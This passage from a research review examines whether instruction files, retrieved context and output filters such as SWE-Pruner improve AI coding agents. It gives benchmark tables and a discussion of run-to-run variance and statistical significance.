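| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 59.9% | 58.7% | 73.2% | 65.2% | 70.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 56.6% | 54.4% | 65.2% | 68.1% | 68.1% |
| GPT-5.1 mini | 47.7% | 47.6% | 54.3% | 50.7% | 55.8% |
| Qwen3-30B-Coder | 31.1% | 32.4% | 45.7% | 47.1% | 53.6% |
| Average | 48.8% | 48.3% | 59.6% | 57.8% | 62.0% |

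Neither the developers' files nor the generated ones produced a statistically significant change in the average success rate compared with no file. The developers' files beat the generated ones by about four percentage points (the 7% in the paper is a relative figure), and chance alone would produce a gap that large about 4% of the time. Results for single agents are less reliable because each agent attempted each task only once. For example, Sonnet's eight-point loss with generated files on CTXBENCH is a difference of 11 tasks.

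Costs rose more consistently. Generated files raised the average cost of a task by 20% on SWE-bench Lite and 23% on CTXBENCH, and the developers' files raised it by an average of about 19%, calculated from the published costs. Part of the increase came from agents following the files' recommendations. They ran more tests, searched more and read more files. They used the package manager `uv` 1.6 times per task when a file mentioned it and almost never otherwise. Most of the generated files included an overview of the project, but the agents did not reach the files that needed changing any sooner.

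Much of the text in the generated files seems to have been redundant. When Gloaguen and colleagues deleted the projects' other documentation, the generated files raised success on CTXBENCH by an average of 2.7 points for the three agents they tested. In another experiment, removing only the testing advice from the generated files lowered GPT-5.2's costs by 21% on CTXBENCH and 16% on SWE-bench Lite, with no significant change in success.

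This resembles the result for neutral chunks in code completion, which took up space but barely changed accuracy. However, instructions may add more overhead than retrieved code because an agent acts on them as well as reading them.

### A second trial, with context on demand

*Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (Khatri, 2026) reports a smaller trial with newer models and an added condition closer to retrieval. The agents worked with no instruction file, with the whole file in the prompt, or with a set of reference pages they could open when they wanted. The tasks came from three Python projects, and each agent attempted each task three times per condition. The table gives the number of successful runs out of 288.

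| Context | Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 | Codex with GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24 of 45 | 30 of 51 |
| Whole file in the prompt | 25 of 45 | 29 of 51 |
| Pages on demand | 25 of 45 | 27 of 51 |

Khatri calculated that any difference between conditions was below 10 points for Claude Code and 15 points for Codex. Even these wide limits are uncertain because the trial used only 15 tasks for one agent and 17 for the other, and on most of them the agent either always passed or always failed. Another set might include more tasks where context could change the result. Khatri estimated that a trial of this size would detect a true effect of 30 points only 57% of the time, and that detecting a 10-point effect reliably would take 120 to 200 tasks.

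Khatri examined the failed attempts that came closest to passing and found none that would have passed with a fact from the instruction file. In one, the agent needed to write code that renewed a login token before it expired, but it wrote code that retried after a failure instead. On tasks like this, the agent lacks skill rather than information, so retrieval should have little effect.

Context sometimes saved the agent work. One project's file warned that the full test suite took more than 20 minutes. Claude Code ran the full suite 3.7 times per attempt without the warning, 2.4 times with the file in its prompt and 1.7 times with pages on demand, and it finished about 24% sooner with either kind of context. These results come from five tasks in one project, and Codex showed no such saving. Khatri also cites a study by Lulla and colleagues in which instruction files lowered running time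 and output length, so the cost increase that Gloaguen and colleagues measured does not always occur.

### A filter inside the agent

An agent gathers far more text than a completion tool does, and whatever it reads usually stays in its prompt for later steps. When the developers of *SWE-Pruner* examined an agent using Claude Sonnet 4.5, reading files and search results accounted for 76% of its tokens. Their filter removes part of that text before the agent sees it:

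1. The agent runs an ordinary reading or search command and attaches a question, such as "How is authentication handled?"
2. A small model with 0.6 billion parameters reads the question and the output together and gives every token a relevance score.
3. The filter averages the scores of the tokens in each line. If a line has four tokens with scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5, its score is 0.7.
4. Lines above a set threshold go to the agent, and the filter drops the rest.

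If the agent attaches no question, it receives the full output. The agent can change its question at every step, so the filter can drop a line during an early search and keep it later, when the agent needs it. CodeFilter and RepoShapley instead choose the context for a single completion.

The small model learned from about 61,000 examples in which a larger model wrote a question about a piece of code and marked the lines to keep. The labels show which lines are relevant to the question, not which ones make the final code more likely to work, so the filter would probably keep both definitions of `format_price`.

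The main test used SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 issues that people have checked for quality.

| Model | Filter | Solved | Tokens per task | Steps per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | No | 353 (70.6%) | 911,000 | 51.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Yes | 360 (72.0%) | 701,000 | 41.7 |
| GLM-4.6 | No | 277 (55.4%) | 791,000 | 49.3 |
| GLM-4.6 | Yes | 283 (56.6%) | 488,000 | 36.6 |

The filter cut tokens by 23% for Sonnet and 38% for GLM-4.6, while success rose by 1.4 and 1.2 points.

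When a filter removes too much, an agent can also make up for it by reading again. In a separate test with questions about three repositories, GLM-4.6 took 29–41% more steps with the filter than without it. It still used fewer tokens overall, but its answers scored slightly lower on two of the three.

### Whether the gain exceeds chance

A gain of six or seven tasks out of 500 is small compared with how much an agent's results vary between runs. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran twelve combinations of model, software and settings ten times each on the same 500 tasks. The best and worst runs of each combination differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, and the standard deviation was typically 1.5 points.

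Setting the temperature to 0, which should make a model always choose its most probable next token, did not remove the variation between runs. In one pair of runs at that setting, the model's first 93 tokens were identical, but one run then continued with "Let me search" and the other with "Let me check". In the first run, the model put its change in the wrong place and failed. In the second, it solved the task.

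If SWE-Pruner's scores each come from one run and vary by the typical amount, the difference between two scores has a standard deviation of about 2.1 points. A filter with no effect on success would appear to gain 1.4 points or more about one time in four. The 95% confidence interval for Sonnet's change runs from a loss of about 3 points to a gain of nearly 6. Gains for both models are slightly stronger evidence than a gain for one, but they still don't show that the filter improves success. Bjarnason and colleagues estimate that detecting a one-point improvement takes about 36 runs of each version.

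Those studies tested other models, so the variation between runs may differ for Sonnet and GLM-4.6. It also differs among newer models. *WatchPoint* (2026) reports that 113 of 980 web-development tasks switched between pass and fail when the model M2.7 repeated them at temperature 0. In *EvoWeb* (2026), a benchmark that also covers web applications, the overall grade varied by about 0.025 between runs for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.8, but by only 0.004 for Claude Fable 5. With a model as consistent as Fable 5, far fewer runs might be enough to measure a filter's effect.

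This kind of variation is unlikely to explain such large token savings, so SWE-Pruner does make an agent cheaper to run. There is no sign that it lowers success, although a loss of two or three points could have gone undetected.

The SWE-Pruner paper also compares its filter with four other ways of shortening the text, on 50 of the tasks. The agent solved 31 with no filter and 32 with SWE-Pruner, but only 25 to 28 with the alternatives, which included deleting individual tokens and having a model write summaries. Fifty tasks are too few to rank the methods reliably, but the results suggest that an agent's ability to search again does not always make up for a filter that removes the wrong text.

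### Irrelevant code in question answering

None of these trials deliberately gave an agent irrelevant code. Alebachew, Vaishampayan and colleagues (2026) came close by accident in *Beyond Code Snippets*, which tested question answering rather than code writing. They matched Stack Overflow questions to Java projects by searching for each project's name. Some questions turned out to be unrelated to the project, and they kept these as a comparison group.

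Two models from 2024 answered the questions first without retrieval, then with a system that searched the matched project's code. Both models graded every answer from 1 to 10 against the forum's accepted answer. The table shows the average of the two grades.

| Model | Questions | No retrieval | With retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Related to the project | 6.5 | 7.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Unrelated | 7.5 | 6.2 |
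| GPT-4o | Related to the project | 6.9 | 5.2 |
| GPT-4o | Unrelated | 7.0 | 4.2 |

Scores on unrelated questions fell for both models. GPT-4o also did worse on related questions, perhaps because it handled the multi-step system badly, so irrelevant code cannot explain the whole drop. For each model, the change in score was between one and two points worse on unrelated questions than on related ones, and this difference is a better estimate of the harm from irrelevant code than the full drop.

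The system could search up to three times with each of its two search tools, but it had no test to run. Repeated searching did not protect it when the project it searched could not contain the answer. A coding agent in the same position might see its code fail.

### A completion tool in everyday use

There is less evidence from tools that programmers use every day. In *ContextModule*, Guan, Liu and colleagues (2024) report results from ByteDance's internal code-completion system, which is not an agent. They added three kinds of context one after another and measured how often programmers accepted the suggestions.

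| Context added | Relative rise in acceptance rate |
|---|---|
| Code the programmer had recently viewed or edited | 7.1% |
| Similar code from the repository | 6.3% |
| Definitions of functions and data structures | 4.9% |

These are relative changes, so if programmers initially accepted 30% of suggestions, a 7.1% rise would bring the rate to about 32%. Guan and colleagues estimate the combined rise at more than 15%, but they did not test the three kinds separately or switch them all off for comparison. Other changes over the same period could have contributed.

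The figures suggest that retrieval helps on balance in real work. This includes retrieval of similar code, even though it lowered scores in Gu and colleagues' experiments with whole functions. The figures do not show how many good suggestions the added context spoiled. Acceptance is also an imperfect measure of correctness, since a programmer may accept a line that later proves wrong. Researchers could measure both the benefit and the harm by turning retrieval off for a random share of requests and tracking which accepted lines programmers soon rewrote.

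The engineers' first version looked up definitions through a standard programming-language service, which took several hundred milliseconds. Storing the results would have saved time, but the stored definitions were often out of date when the model needed them. The engineers replaced the service with an index that re-reads files as the programmer edits them and returns a definition within 50 milliseconds. In the invoice example, an index like this would replace the old `format_price` soon after the edit, so no filter would have to recognise it as outdated.
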